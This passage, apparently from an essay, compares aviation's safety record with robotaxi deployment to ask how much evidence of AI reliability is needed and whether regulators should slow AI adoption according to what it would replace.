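Aviation is a better guide to how many uses reliability requires than to how many years it takes. Within months, a heavily used system could gather evidence for a target of one failure in 100,000 uses, and Waymo's record shows that a single company could reach a target set per 100 million miles. Any system that changes every few months is still far from meeting a limit of one in a billion. Robotaxis also needed well over a decade of development before they drove most of their miles, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. It is much less clear whether the next system will need as long, since its developers can start with better models and simulators.

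Whether regulators should impose aviation's pace depends on what AI would replace. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one crash with a serious or fatal injury every eight days. If that is right, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. People also flew before aviation was safe, accepting risks that no regulator would allow now. Higgins puts total deaths in civil aviation accidents at about 185,000. The case for going slowly is stronger when the existing system is already very safe, or when one fault could harm many people before anyone could switch the AI off. An AI system that flew airliners would meet both conditions, while one that prescribes acne cream meets neither.
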